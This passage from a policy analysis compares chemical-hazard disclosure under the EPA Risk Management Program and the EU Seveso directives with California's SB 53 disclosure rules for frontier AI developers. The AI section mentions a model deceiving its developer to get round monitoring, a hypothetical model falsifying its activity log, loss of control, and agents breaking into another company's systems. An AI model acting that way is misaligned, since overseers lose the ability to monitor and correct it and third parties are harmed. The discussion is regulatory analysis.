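Shipp could have learned from a Tier II form what the building in Athens held, but not how far an explosion or gas cloud would have reached. Congress had addressed that question in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990. Section 112(r) directs EPA to require high-hazard sites to prepare a risk management plan with release scenarios, an accident history, and programmes for preventing and responding to accidents. The section also closed much of the gap that Montgomery had found in federal accident prevention.

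The resulting Risk Management Program, under which the depot in West had filed its plan, covers sites that hold more than a threshold quantity of a toxic or flammable chemical on EPA's list. According to EPA's *Fact Sheet*, it now covers about 11,500 sites, including refineries, food factories, farm suppliers and waterworks. *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), EPA's latest proposal to change the rules, describes three levels of regulation. The lightest is for processes that have had no accident with off-site consequences in five years and have no public places, such as schools or hospitals, within reach of their worst case. The strictest applies mainly to the chemical industry. A company's worst-case calculation therefore affects how closely EPA regulates it, as well as what its neighbours might learn.

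### One scenario, step by step

The imagined water plant keeps 4,000 pounds of chlorine in two one-ton containers. That is above EPA's 2,500-pound threshold for chlorine, so the company must file a plan.

The company starts with the single vessel whose failure would send the gas farthest. Here that is one container, so it counts 2,000 pounds and leaves out the rest. For a gas, it must assume that the whole amount escapes in ten minutes, or 200 pounds a minute, in a light wind and stable air that keep the cloud together. It may count the effect of a barrier that works by itself, such as an enclosure, but not of equipment that needs power or an operator. Such a calculation would have excluded the refrigeration, scrubber and flare at Bhopal.

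EPA publishes tables that convert the rate of release into a distance, with separate values for open country and built-up areas. The distance runs from the tank to where the gas has thinned to a set concentration, called the endpoint. Nearly everyone could breathe chlorine at its endpoint for an hour and still escape without lasting harm, but people nearer the tank might not. Because the distance varies with the surroundings, the arithmetic here uses two miles as a round figure.

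The company then draws a circle with a two-mile radius around the container and uses census data to estimate how many people live inside it. The circle covers about 12.6 square miles, so at 800 people per square mile the plan would report about 10,000 residents. The plan must also note the schools, hospitals and similar places inside the circle.

The result depends heavily on the distance, because the area grows with its square. The same calculation gives about 16,000 people at two and a half miles and 2,500 at one mile. A company could therefore sharply cut the population at risk by moving to smaller containers, and a neighbour who compared the two plans could see the reduction.

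A real cloud would follow the wind instead of filling the circle. If it covered a twelfth of the area, it would reach about 840 of the 10,000 people. The smaller number is a better guide to how many people one accident might hurt, but nobody can tell in advance which 840 it would reach, so all 10,000 have reason to want the information.

### Why the scenarios never went online

The first plans were due in June 1999, and EPA intended to publish them on the internet. The FBI and the chemical industry objected that a searchable national collection would help terrorists choose targets. Environmental and community groups replied that neighbours had a right to the scenarios, that companies would reduce hazards if people could compare plants, and that hiding a dangerous tank did not make it safer. Writers on AI risk call true information like this an information hazard, because publishing it could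 help someone cause harm.

Congress sided mostly with the FBI. The Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act of 1999 limited public access to each plan's off-site consequence analysis, according to Mondaq's legal briefing *RMP Rulemaking Redux* (2026). That analysis contains the distances and population estimates. The act also required companies to summarise the analysis at a public meeting within about six months, although small businesses could post a notice instead.

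In 2000, EPA assessed the benefits of disclosure and found that it would probably reduce the number and severity of accidents. The Justice Department assessed the danger of posting the scenarios online. In *Proposed Rule Doesn't Consider the Latest Research, Threats to Communities* (2026), Abby Chernila and Izzy Pacenza summarise the department's argument that terrorists who could not obtain weapons of mass destruction might try to cause a chemical release. They also quote its finding that over 7,000 worst-case scenarios for toxic chemicals, almost half of the total, each had more than 1,000 people within reach. The department acknowledged that not all of them would be hurt, but judged that injuries to even a small proportion would make such an attack one of the worst in American history.

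The EPA and Justice Department assessments were both forecasts. EPA had no record of how companies behaved when their scenarios were online, and the Justice Department had no record of anyone using a scenario to plan an attack. Because the government then kept the scenarios offline, nobody could test either forecast.

### The reading rooms

Today a resident can read a paper copy of a scenario in a federal reading room. In its 2026 proposal, EPA puts the limit at ten plants a year, located anywhere in the country. She can also see the analysis for every plant whose worst case extends into the planning district where she lives or works. This second allowance is generous in principle, since it covers the plants that could hurt her.

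EPA concedes that even large states have few reading rooms and that these are generally far from the communities at risk. A resident must also already suspect that there is something to look up. EPA's online Vulnerable Zone Indicator System can tell her whether an address may lie within reach of a regulated plant, and a company may choose to share its worst-case scenario if she asks. But neither gives her a right to see the scenario without traveling to a reading room.

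After the attacks of September 2001, EPA also took the rest of the plans off its website, including accident histories and emergency arrangements. The 1999 act had restricted only the off-site analysis. Anyone who wanted the other sections had to visit a reading room, find a state or local official with access to the database, or file a request under the Freedom of Information Act. EPA acknowledged in 2022 that it had restricted more than the law required.

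### Three rules in seven years

After the explosion at West, President Obama ordered federal agencies in August 2013 to improve chemical safety. EPA published new rules on 13 January 2017, a week before he left office. They required facilities to give the public more information, have outsiders conduct audits after some accidents, and hold exercises with local emergency services. Oil, paper and chemical companies also had to study safer technologies.

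Industry groups petitioned against the 2017 rules within weeks, and the new administration delayed them. In December 2019 EPA rescinded most of them, including several of the information provisions. Most of the requirements never took effect, according to EPA's *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026).

In March 2024 the Biden administration restored many of them and added a new way for people near a plant to get information. Anyone who lives, works or spends significant time within six miles may ask the company for the names of its regulated chemicals, its accident history, its emergency arrangements and its schedule of exercises. The company must answer within 45 days, in languages other than English if necessary, and keep a record of the request for five years. EPA chose six miles because 90 per cent of the worst-case distances for toxic chemicals are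 no longer than that.

The company must also disclose some of the safety recommendations it has turned down, with its reasons. Neighbours can then ask about a rejected repair at a public meeting, which they could not do from a list of chemicals alone.

At the same time, EPA opened the RMP Public Data Tool, a website with a map that showed most of the plans' contents but not the off-site analysis. For the first time since 2001, a resident could find out in a few minutes which regulated plants were nearby and what accidents they had reported.

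These gains were fragile. Several states and industry groups sued, and EPA rejected an industry petition for reconsideration in December 2024, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*. Mondaq reports that companies do not have to answer requests until 10 May 2027. Chernila and Pacenza write that EPA removed the data tool in April 2025, about a year after it opened.

### The proposal of February 2026

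On 24 February 2026 EPA proposed to cancel the right to ask companies for information, before companies had to comply with it. EPA would instead publish much of the same information through the data tool, which would have no map and would let users search only by county or plant name. It would also drop the requirements to translate the information and to disclose rejected recommendations.

| Way to get information | Who can use it | Includes the worst-case distance? | Status |
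|---|---|---|---|
| Federal reading room | Anyone, with a limit on plants outside their own district | Yes, on paper | Open |
| Request to the company under the 2024 rule | People who live, work or spend significant time within six miles | No, unless the company volunteers it | Due on 10 May 2027; EPA proposes to cancel it |
| Data tool of 2024 | Anyone, with a map | No | Removed in April 2025 |
| Data tool as proposed in 2026 | Anyone, by county or plant name | No | Proposed |

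EPA argues that a website would treat every plant alike and save companies about $12.7 million a year. It also argues that a county search would let residents discover plants they had not heard of while making the data less useful to criminals. Anyone who wanted more information could ask the local emergency planning committee. However, in a 2023 survey that EPA cites, states reported 2,554 active committees and about 1,236 that were inactive or of unknown status, so residents in about a third of districts might find nobody to ask. EPA suggests that the tool would help identify those districts.

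The proposal also includes a stricter alternative, in which EPA would take the tool offline permanently. The agency admits that this might deprive emergency planners of critical information. It acknowledged in 2022 that keeping the data offline could violate the Freedom of Information Act, which requires agencies to post records that people request repeatedly.

Chernila and Pacenza wrote their objections for the Environmental Data and Governance Initiative, a network of academics and non-profit staff that tracks government data. They divide EPA's estimate of the cost of sharing information by the number of regulated sites and get about $1,100 per site per year. Costs vary between sites, but EPA's own figures also suggest that cost is a weak reason for small towns to support the proposal. EPA estimates that the entire proposal would save 590 small government bodies an average of $2,150 each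 over ten years. Only about a twentieth of the total projected savings come from sharing less information, and most would come from no longer requiring companies to adopt safer technology.

The critics also complain that the public had to comment on changes to a tool that EPA had already removed. EPA extended the comment period to 11 May, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Proposed to Revise Its Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), and received about 31,000 comments. An August briefing from the law firm Spencer Fane, *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), predicts a final rule late in the year. In late September, Earthjustice's *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention* still described the changes as proposed. Until EPA issues a final rule, the 2024 requirements remain in force with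 their original deadlines.

### How much the secrecy protects

A complete set of scenarios would let an attacker anywhere rank every regulated plant in the country by the number of people a release could reach, without drawing attention to himself. The FBI was right to take this advantage seriously in 1999.

The scenarios would help an attacker less than it first appears, because they contain little about any single plant that he could not work out himself. EPA publishes the method, census data are public, and in most states a Tier II form gives the chemical and an approximate quantity. The restriction mainly withholds the ranking of plants by how many people a release could affect. The scenarios also do not help him with the harder task of reaching the tank and breaking it open.

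EPA cites a 2021 study that documented 84 deliberate attacks on chemical sites. Excluding attacks on transport and pipelines, none of the terrorist attacks in the study's database took place in North America after the 1970s. EPA also says it knows of no new data linking the publication of sensitive plan information to more crime. But the scenarios have never been freely available online, so the absence of attacks cannot show that publishing them would be safe. Terrorists may have little interest in chemical plants, or they may have been stopped by the restriction or by guards and fences.

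Better evidence exists for the less sensitive parts of the plans. The Toxics Release Inventory has identified plants publicly since 1989, and EPA cites it as proof that the government can publish such data without increasing the security risk. This weakens the case for removing the map. Removing it would hinder a resident who wants to know what is near her house, perhaps just across a county line, much more than a determined attacker. The attacker would be willing to search several counties and could look up each plant's address from its name.

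Chernila and Pacenza ask EPA either to restore the full tool or to provide "irrefutable evidence" that doing so would put more people at risk than it would help. That standard is too strict, because only an attack could provide such proof. A fairer standard would weigh the likely harm on each side, and accidents have been far more common than attacks. According to Earthjustice, companies in the programme have reported more than 2,800 incidents since 2004, in which 113 people died and over 760,000 had to evacuate or shelter indoors. These incidents show that residents often have to react to a leak, and that knowing about the plant beforehand might help them. Few can have been close to the worst case, so they do not show how many lives publishing the scenarios would save.

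How much it helps is less certain. EPA cites a 2020 review of research on preparing the public for chemical and similar emergencies, and a 2025 update. The update found that any education before an incident improved people's knowledge and their intention to act, and that more intensive training worked better. But intentions are weaker evidence than what people do during a gas release, and a database that residents have to find for themselves is a much weaker form of education than training. The findings support sending people clear instructions more than posting scenarios.

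Instructions would not give residents all the information they lose under the restriction. Someone who knows to shut her windows when the siren sounds still cannot tell whether her child's school lies within the circle, or whether a company's new tank has doubled the number of people at risk. Those facts matter when she decides where to live or whether to oppose a permit. A town council would need the same facts before it could agree to the risk on residents' behalf. Local officials can obtain them, but residents would then have to trust the council's judgement without easily checking it.

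The security argument also supports requiring safer methods. If a large tank of poisonous gas is an attractive target, a company that replaces the gas or stores less of it protects its neighbours from both terrorists and accidents, and has less to hide. The 2024 rule required some refineries and chemical plants to study safer methods and, in certain cases, adopt them. EPA now proposes to keep the study only for newly built processes, because it says it lacks data showing that the wider requirement prevents accidents. Chernila and Pacenza argue that if an attack would be terrible enough to justify secrecy, it would also be terrible enough to justify safeguards. This does not refute the concern about publication, since the government could reasonably restrict information and require safeguards. But it does count against citing the danger of an attack when withholding information and ignoring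 it when deciding how much hazard to allow.

The six-mile rule seems the most promising compromise tried so far. It directs information to the people in danger, and because the company records each request, an attacker would leave a trail at every plant he asked about. But a tenth of the worst-case distances are longer than six miles, so the rule leaves out some people. It also leaves out the scenario itself, which residents can see only by travelling to a reading room. Although no federal rule requires it, a company could instead tell every household within its plant's worst-case distance that it lives there. An attacker would learn about one plant at a time, and residents would not have to know what to ask for.

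## The Seveso directives: information owed to residents without their asking

Since 1990, the Seveso directives, named after a town in northern Italy, have required European governments to send safety information to people near dangerous chemical plants, whether or not they ask for it. No federal rule in the United States requires this. A directive sets a result that every member country must achieve and leaves each government to write its own rules for doing so.

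### The accident of 1976

On 10 July 1976, a reactor overheated at a chemical plant in Meda, north of Milan. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche and made trichlorophenol, an ingredient of weedkillers and disinfectants. A safety disc burst, and a cloud containing dioxin, an extremely toxic by-product of the process, drifted south over Seveso and neighbouring towns.

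The company told local officials that a herbicide vapour had escaped and warned against eating produce from nearby gardens. Over the following days, small animals died and children developed skin sores. The company's Swiss laboratories soon identified dioxin, but the Italian authorities did not learn of it until about ten days after the release. The first families left their homes on 26 July, after living in the contamination for sixteen days, and more than 700 people eventually had to leave.

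At Bhopal, a warning had to come before the leak or within minutes of it to do much good. At Seveso, dioxin stayed in the soil and on the houses, so people's exposure grew each day they weren't told, and telling them a week late would still have helped. legalblog.ie's *Major Accident Hazards [EU]* credits the Seveso accident with prompting the first European law on major accident hazards.

### From advice to a duty to inform

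That law, the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 82/501/EEC* (1982), was mainly about preventing accidents. Manufacturers had to take all measures necessary to prevent a major accident and be ready to prove that they had identified the hazards. Those with large quantities of listed substances also had to tell the authorities how an accident could happen and how they planned to prevent one. Montgomery found no comparable federal power in the United States as late as 1986.

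Residents gained much less. Governments had to inform people at risk "in an appropriate manner" about safety measures and how to behave in an accident. The directive did not require anyone to tell residents which chemical threatened them, and it barred the authorities from using companies' information for any purpose except the one they had requested it for.

The directive began to apply to existing plants on 8 January 1985, five weeks after the leak at Bhopal. *Council Directive 87/216/EEC* (1987) tightened the rules for several very toxic substances, including methyl isocyanate, the chemical released at Bhopal. A plant now had to notify the authorities if it held 150 kilograms of it. British regulations reproduced by BAILII, a free legal database, had previously set the limit at one tonne. The amendment gave residents no new information, and a plant like Bhopal's, with some forty tons,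 would have exceeded either limit.

The next change followed a fire in November 1986 at a warehouse near Basel, Switzerland, where firefighting water washed pesticides into the Rhine, killing fish far downstream. Three weeks later, the Council asked the European Commission to review the rules. *Council Directive 88/610/EEC* (1988) extended them to more chemical stores and rewrote the article on public information. Governments now had to give this information to people at risk "without their having to request it", repeat it at intervals and make it generally available. A new annex listed eleven items of information, including the names of the dangerous substances, the possible effects of an accident on the population, and how officials would warn people.

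*Council Directive 96/82/EC* (Council of the European Union, 1996) replaced the 1982 law. Its preamble cites Bhopal and a gas disaster in Mexico City as evidence of the danger of placing hazardous sites near homes, and the directive required planning policies to take account of the need to keep the two apart. Companies with the largest quantities of chemicals had to write a safety report showing that they had identified their hazards and set up a system for managing them. Before such a plant could start up, the authority had to examine the report and either send the company its conclusions or forbid the plant to open. The public gained access to the reports and a right to be consulted on emergency plans for the surrounding area.

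### What residents receive

The current law is the European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), often called Seveso III. The Commission proposed it mainly because the EU had changed its system for classifying chemicals, but also to give the public better information, according to the Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2010)781* (2010), available on EU Monitor.

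The directive sorts sites into a lower and an upper tier by the quantity of dangerous substances they hold. For chlorine, the lower tier starts at 10 tonnes and the upper tier at 25, so the imagined American water plant, with less than two tonnes, would owe its neighbours nothing. The depot at West, which reported about 245 tonnes of ammonium nitrate and held about 15 tonnes of ammonia, would also have fallen below the lower tier, which starts at 1,250 tonnes for ammonium nitrate fertiliser and 50 tonnes for ammonia. The American inventory rules cover much smaller sites but give neighbours less information.

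Sites in both tiers must make basic facts permanently available to the public, including online. Annex V of the directive, *Items of information to the public*, lists these facts, which include what the site does, its dangerous substances and their main dangers in simple terms, how officials will warn people, what people should do, and the date of the last inspection. An upper-tier site must also summarize the main types of accident that could happen, their possible effects, and the measures in place to control them. Where the directive covers a substance by type of hazard, a site may give a generic name or hazard class instead of naming the chemical.

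Article 14, *Information to the public*, gives people near upper-tier sites two further rights. Governments must ensure that everyone likely to be affected by a major accident regularly receives "clear and intelligible information" about safety measures and what to do in an accident, without having to ask for it. This information must go out at least every five years, including to schools, hospitals and neighbouring sites. Anyone may also request the safety report and the inventory of dangerous substances.

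Europeans can read a summary of a plant's main accident scenarios at home, but the summary need not include the distance an accident could reach or the number of people it could affect. Americans have to travel to a reading room to see a plant's worst-case scenario, which includes both figures.

### A say in the decision, without a veto

American law gives local committees information about a plant but no power over it. Article 15 of the European directive, *Public consultation and participation in decision-making*, requires governments to consult the people concerned before approving a new site, a significant change to an existing one, or new construction nearby that could make an accident more likely or more serious.

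The authority must announce the project early, say who will decide and when, and make the main reports and advice available. It must accept comments before the decision and ensure that they are "duly taken into account". Afterwards it must publish its reasons and explain how it took the comments into account. The rule about new buildings addresses the planning failure in West, Texas. A European town that wanted a nursing home or a school beside a site the directive covers would have to tell residents about the hazard and consult them first.

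For general plans, such as a policy on where hazardous sites may go, the directive comes closer to giving residents the early say that Jasanoff wanted than it does for single projects. It applies to these plans the rules that the European Union (2003) adopted for environmental planning, which let the public comment "when all options are open". For a single project, the notice may already include a draft decision, and by then the company has usually chosen its chemicals and process.

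The directive doesn't give individual commenters a veto. An individual veto would raise the difficulty that Hansson identified. Unlike the proposal for siting nuclear waste, the directive doesn't give the town as a whole a veto either. Whether the procedure amounts to public consent depends largely on who decides. It comes reasonably close if the decision belongs to an elected council whose voters live beside the site. If a regional or national official decides, the town only advises on whether it should bear the risk.

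Article 15 also limits consultation to new plants and major changes, whereas Van de Poel wanted the people exposed to have influence at every stage. A family that moves in beside a plant built in 1970 will get safety advice, but nobody will ask them whether the plant should stay.

### Secrecy and the courts

Under Article 22, anyone can request the information that the authorities hold about a site. An authority may refuse only on the grounds in Directive 2003/4/EC, the EU's general law on public access to environmental information. A company can ask the authority to withhold parts of its safety report or inventory on the same grounds, and if the authority agrees, the company must supply a version without them. The public version of the safety report must still include at least general information about the hazards and their potential effects.

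Directive 2003/4/EC implements part of the Aarhus Convention, a 1998 United Nations treaty that gives the public rights to environmental information, participation in decisions and court review. *Seveso III* (Swords, 2015), written by an engineer for other engineers, explains how the two texts limit secrecy. An authority must read each ground for refusal narrowly and weigh the interest in secrecy against the public interest in disclosure. In a dispute over fungicide trials, the EU's Court of Justice held that the authority must weigh these interests case by case, even if national law sets general criteria. If the authority can separate the secret parts of a document from the rest, it must release the rest.

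A stricter rule applies to emissions. Swords reports that authorities cannot refuse a request for information on emissions into the environment. The rule overrides commercial confidentiality, but authorities can still refuse on some other grounds, including public security. It is therefore most useful to residents who want to know what a plant has already released. It helps less with possible accidents, because officials who withhold accident scenarios are more likely to cite terrorism than trade secrets, and a hypothetical leak may not count as an emission.

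British regulators had put safety reports on a public register, but after the attacks of September 2001 a minister prohibited their disclosure on security grounds, and the ban lasted until June 2015. Members of the public could still request a report under separate environmental rules. According to a government consultation that Swords quotes, officials had redacted two reports in eight years. He infers that only two people had obtained one this way. Low interest could explain the figure, but few residents can have known that they could still request the reports.

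Article 23 of the European Union directive lets a person whose request for information fails seek a review of the authority's decision. It also lets the people concerned challenge in court the decisions on which the authority must consult them. A court can therefore strike down a permit granted unlawfully, but it will not decide whether the town should want the plant. The article does not mention people who should have received safety advice and did not, so the duty to provide that advice unasked, which most distinguishes the European law, has the weakest guarantee. National law may give these people a remedy.

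### One resident and one plant

Suppose the company with forty tonnes of toxic gas near a town of ten thousand people is in an EU country, and the gas is chlorine. The site falls in the Seveso upper tier. Once the plant is running, a woman who lives half a mile away can learn the following.

| What she wants to know or do | What she has to do | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Learn what the site does, that it holds chlorine, and when inspectors last visited | Look online | The authority may withhold details on a legal ground |
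| Learn how the warning will sound and what to do | Nothing, since the information must reach her at least every five years | Nobody has to check that she understood it |
| Learn what kinds of accident could happen | Look online or read what she receives | A summary is enough |
| Read the full safety report and inventory | Write to the authority | The company may ask the authority to withhold parts |
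| Find out what inspectors concluded | Write to the authority | The same grounds for secrecy apply |
| Oppose a second tank | Respond to the public notice | The authority must consider her comments but can reject them |

The safety advice goes to people whom an accident could affect, so a resident who receives it knows that somebody has calculated that a leak could reach her house, even if this isn't stated in the text. An American resident would have to look this up for herself.

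Under Article 22, a resident can obtain only information that the authority holds. If the company commissions an audit and keeps it in its own files, as Union Carbide did at Bhopal, the article does not entitle her to a copy. She has a better chance of learning about any faults the audit found from public inspectors, if they found them too.

### How well governments comply

Every four years, governments report to the Commission on how they apply the directive. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) summarises their returns for 2019 to 2022. The directive covered 11,059 sites in 2022, of which about 43 per cent were in the upper tier. The Annex V information was permanently available for 96 per cent of all sites. Safety advice was "actively made available" for 96 per cent of upper-tier sites, up from 91 per cent in the previous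 period, and the remaining 4 per cent amounts to about 190 sites.

These percentages overstate how well the law works, because governments reported on themselves and the figures measure whether information existed, which is easier to achieve than getting it to people. Twenty-two of the 27 countries relied on the internet to keep the safety advice available, and five relied on leaflets. A web page satisfies the duty to publish, but it does not reach residents who have never heard of the plant. The words added in 1988 were meant to ensure that such residents were informed.

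*Good Practice Report* (Struckl and Wood, 2024) summarises meetings that the Commission's Joint Research Centre held in 2022 with plant inspectors from 25 countries. Nearly all the countries said that they do not actively check whether people have read or understood the information, and the directive does not require them to. Technical experts generally write the information, and the inspectors doubted that the public could follow it. One country put nothing online, for security reasons.

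In about two-thirds of the countries, the company's own analysis determines who counts as at risk. Analysts usually assume the worst accident they consider plausible, whereas American companies must model the release of a vessel's entire contents. A European zone may therefore be smaller than an American one around the same tank, and people just outside it would receive nothing. The advantage of the European method is that people inside the zone get a letter or leaflet, at least in the countries that send them.

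Struckl and Wood list reassuring the community that the company understands its risks and manages them properly as one aim of the information. This aim fits poorly with informed consent. Someone deciding whether to oppose a second tank needs to know if the company manages its risks badly, and an official who sets out to reassure her has a reason to leave that out. Officials do have good reasons to avoid needless fear, and calm residents may follow instructions better. Some inspectors described a choice between giving more detail for transparency and giving less to avoid frightening people.

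The record on emergency plans is weaker. Authorities must test the plan for the area around an upper-tier site at least every three years, but in 2022 they had not done so for 21 per cent of the plans. Governments mostly blamed the pandemic, and some cited a lack of staff or money. Leaflets tell residents to wait for instructions, which authorities may be less prepared to give if they haven't rehearsed.

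Inspectors in Europe also have power over the plants. During the four years, nine countries shut down a total of 67 sites because the companies' safety measures were seriously deficient. Residents benefit from those closures even if they have never read a leaflet, so it is hard to say how much of the directive's success comes from informing them.

The Commission treats the low number of accidents as evidence that the directive works. Governments had published 87 events from the period in its accident database, 62 of them major accidents and 24 near misses. Only one person outside a site died. The numbers are incomplete because a report can take two years to appear. The death counts also conflict, since the Commission's text gives 40 in all while its chart adds up to 24. The figures are consistent with the directive preventing accidents, but without a comparison with similar plants it doesn't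 cover, they don't show how many accidents would have happened without it.

### The fire at Rouen

In the early hours of 26 September 2019, fire broke out at an upper-tier site in Rouen, northern France, where the American company Lubrizol made additives for lubricating oils. The fire also destroyed part of a neighbouring warehouse, and black smoke drifted across the city and the farmland beyond. Nobody died. Officials waited about five hours to sound the sirens because they feared that people would panic in the night. The company at Institute had defended its delay in much the same way in 1985.

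Residents woke to soot and a strong smell, and wanted to know what had burned. On 1 October, five days after the fire, the French authorities published the list of Lubrizol's products, which covered more than 5,000 tonnes. Identifying the contents of the neighbouring warehouse took longer. Meanwhile, officials gave assurances about the air that many people did not believe, and stopped farmers under the smoke from selling milk and crops.

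The directive had not entitled residents to a faster answer. The information Lubrizol had to publish in advance could describe many of its products by hazard class, and the full inventory was available only on request. An authority normally has a month to answer such a request, which is soon enough for someone deciding whether to buy a house but too late for a parent deciding whether to let a child play in the garden that afternoon. The American rule on release notices is faster but requires the company to tell only officials.

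With a prompt list of what had burned, doctors and independent chemists could have started work on the first day, and residents would have had less reason to suspect that officials were hiding something. The list would not have settled whether the smoke was dangerous. Burning turns chemicals into other chemicals, as the dispute over hydrogen cyanide at Bhopal had shown, and only measurements of the air and soot could establish what people had breathed. The Commission's report covers the year of the fire but does not mention the fire. Under its measure of public information, a site with an up-to-date web page would be compliant even if the neighbours had waited a long time to learn what had burned.

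## California, New York and Illinois: what frontier AI developers must disclose

California enacted the first of three state disclosure laws for frontier AI developers in September 2025, and New York and Illinois have since adopted most of its provisions. If a frontier model caused an accident in California, its developer would have to tell a state agency, but the agency would never have to show the report to the public. By comparison, residents of Rouen waited five days after the fire there for a list of what had burned.

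The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) justifies compulsory disclosure on the grounds that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them provided "consistent and sufficient" information. The act gives no evidence for this claim, though the chemical industry's record makes it easy to believe.

### Which developers and which risks

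SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Later rounds of training count towards the total. A developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and has more duties.

Every frontier developer must publish a short report on each model it releases, tell the state about critical safety incidents, and not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only large developers must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments. The act's civil penalties apply only to them, so a smaller developer that hid an incident would break the law without risking a fine under it. Size is judged by revenue, so a company that had raised billions from investors but sold nothing would count as small.

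Computing power is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. California's lawmakers acknowledged that smaller models may pose catastrophic risks in the future, and from 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions.

The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or escape the control of its developer or user. The leak at Institute would probably have been too small to meet this definition. A model that gave dangerous medical advice to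 one patient at a time would not meet it either, however many it harmed.

### What developers must publish

A large developer must publish its framework on its website. The framework describes how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, reduces that risk, uses outside assessors, and protects its unreleased model weights (the numbers learned in training that make the model work). It must also cover the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model will evade human oversight. The company reviews the framework every year and must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

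Each AI developer chooses its own danger thresholds and tests, so two developers could test the same ability in different ways and reach opposite conclusions. By contrast, EPA makes every operator of a chlorine tank assume that the contents escape in ten minutes, so neighbours can compare two plants. No official has to approve a developer's framework, whereas European inspectors examine a chemical plant's safety report before the plant opens. SB 53 mainly adds a legal duty for the developer to follow the framework it has written. Because a developer risks a penalty if it breaks a promise in the framework, its lawyers have a reason to keep the promises vague.

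The transparency report is due by the day the developer releases a new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer must list the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can put all this in the longer "system card" that developers often publish with a model.

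Nobody outside the company has a right to comment before a model is released, whereas people near a new European chemical site can comment before it is approved. The transparency report must give the public a way to contact the developer, but the developer does not have to reply. Companies must publish a report only when they make a model available to others, so a company that kept its most capable model for its own engineers would never have to publish one on it.

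The ban on materially false or misleading statements applies to these documents and to anything else a developer says about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A similar rule might have prohibited Union Carbide's assurance that a disaster like Bhopal could not happen at its plant in Institute, West Virginia.

### What developers tell only the state

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Only officials with a specific need to know may read these summaries. Developers and members of the public can also report incidents confidentially through an online portal, described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

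A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to the office only has to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. A chemical company must report a leak immediately and suggest precautions, neither of which SB 53 requires. A developer can file its report before it knows why a model misbehaved, which may take longer to work out than the source of a chemical leak, and can amend the report later.

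The act recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or copies them without permission, in a way "that results in death or bodily injury". Theft alone does not count.
2. "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk." On the natural reading, this means harm on the scale in the act's definition: more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.
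3. "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury." One injury is enough, but the act does not define loss of control.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round the company's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour, and only if it shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Deception is the only kind of incident that developers must report when nobody has been hurt and nothing damaged. The 1986 chemical act, by contrast, covers any large enough leak that leaves the site, harmful or not. SB 53 might not require a developer to report that its model broke into another company's computers if nobody was injured, as happened when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

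Lawmakers had reason to keep the list short because software companies deal with security problems constantly, and an agency that received a report of each one could miss the serious ones. Chemical regulators avoided this problem by requiring reports only above a threshold in pounds, but AI has no agreed unit for the size of a failure. Even so, the theft of a frontier model's weights is rare and serious enough to report before anyone is injured.

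Suppose a developer with revenue of $2 billion a year trains a model in California and uses it internally before releasing it.

| What happens | What the company must tell the state | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers use the unreleased model for four months | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk, normally every three months | The company's general framework |
| A spy copies the weights, and nobody is hurt | Nothing | Nothing |
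| Outside any test, the model falsifies its activity log to escape monitoring, which shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | An incident report within 15 days | Perhaps an anonymous entry in a yearly summary |
| The company releases the model | Nothing more | The transparency report, with any redactions |
| An attacker uses the model's expert help to make a chemical weapon and kills 60 people | An incident report within 15 days, and an alert within 24 hours if more people are in imminent danger | News coverage, and perhaps an anonymous entry in a yearly summary |

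The company has to report the falsified log only if it concludes that catastrophic risk has materially increased. Union Carbide had to make a similar judgement about the cloud at Institute, West Virginia, and got it wrong.

### Secrets the company checks for itself

A chemical company that withholds a substance's name under section 322 of the 1986 act must give EPA the name and justify keeping it secret. An AI developer decides for itself which redactions to its framework or transparency report are necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what it has removed and why, as far as the same concerns allow, and keep the original for five years, but it does not have to send the original to anyone.

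If a developer redacts the result of a test of whether its model can help with nerve agents, the missing passage might contain details that would help a poisoner or just an embarrassing score. A neighbour who reads "isocyanate" on a chemical form at least learns what kind of danger she faces. SB 53 does not require the developer to replace the redacted result with a general description of the hazard, and readers of the transparency report have no agency to petition.

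The attorney general could still argue that an unnecessary redaction makes the document non-compliant and seek a penalty, but he would first have to suspect what the redaction hid. A chemical company's secrecy claim can also go unchallenged for years, but an official already holds the withheld information. AI developers have better grounds than most chemical companies for hiding some passages, since a full account of how a model helped design a weapon would itself be dangerous. That danger justifies keeping the passage from the public, but it is a poor reason to keep it from the regulator.

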